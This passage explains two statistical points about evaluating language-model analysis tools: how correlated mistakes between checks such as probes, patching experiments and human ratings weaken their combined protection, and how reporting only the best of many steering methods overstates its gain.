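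Two tools provide more protection than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose 10% of bad sites pass each tool's test. If the tools' mistakes are independent, 1% of bad sites pass both tests. That rises to 5.5% if the mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, and to 10% if they are identical. A probe and a mean difference computed from the same examples are likely to share mistakes, for instance if all the positive examples are longer than the negative ones. A patching experiment and a human rating of the final text are less likely to share them.

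Choosing the best of many candidates on one test set creates another error: it tends to overstate the winner's gain, even with an accurate measure. In Liu's study, the uncertainty in the accuracy change for one steering method was about 1.3 percentage points (one standard error). If 29 useless methods had independent errors of that size, the best would appear to gain about 2.7 points on average. The real methods were tested on the same questions, which makes the expected gain smaller, but a developer who reported only the winner would still tend to report an improvement that does not exist. Testing the winner on new questions removes this error, but a faulty list of phrases would misjudge the new answers in the same way.
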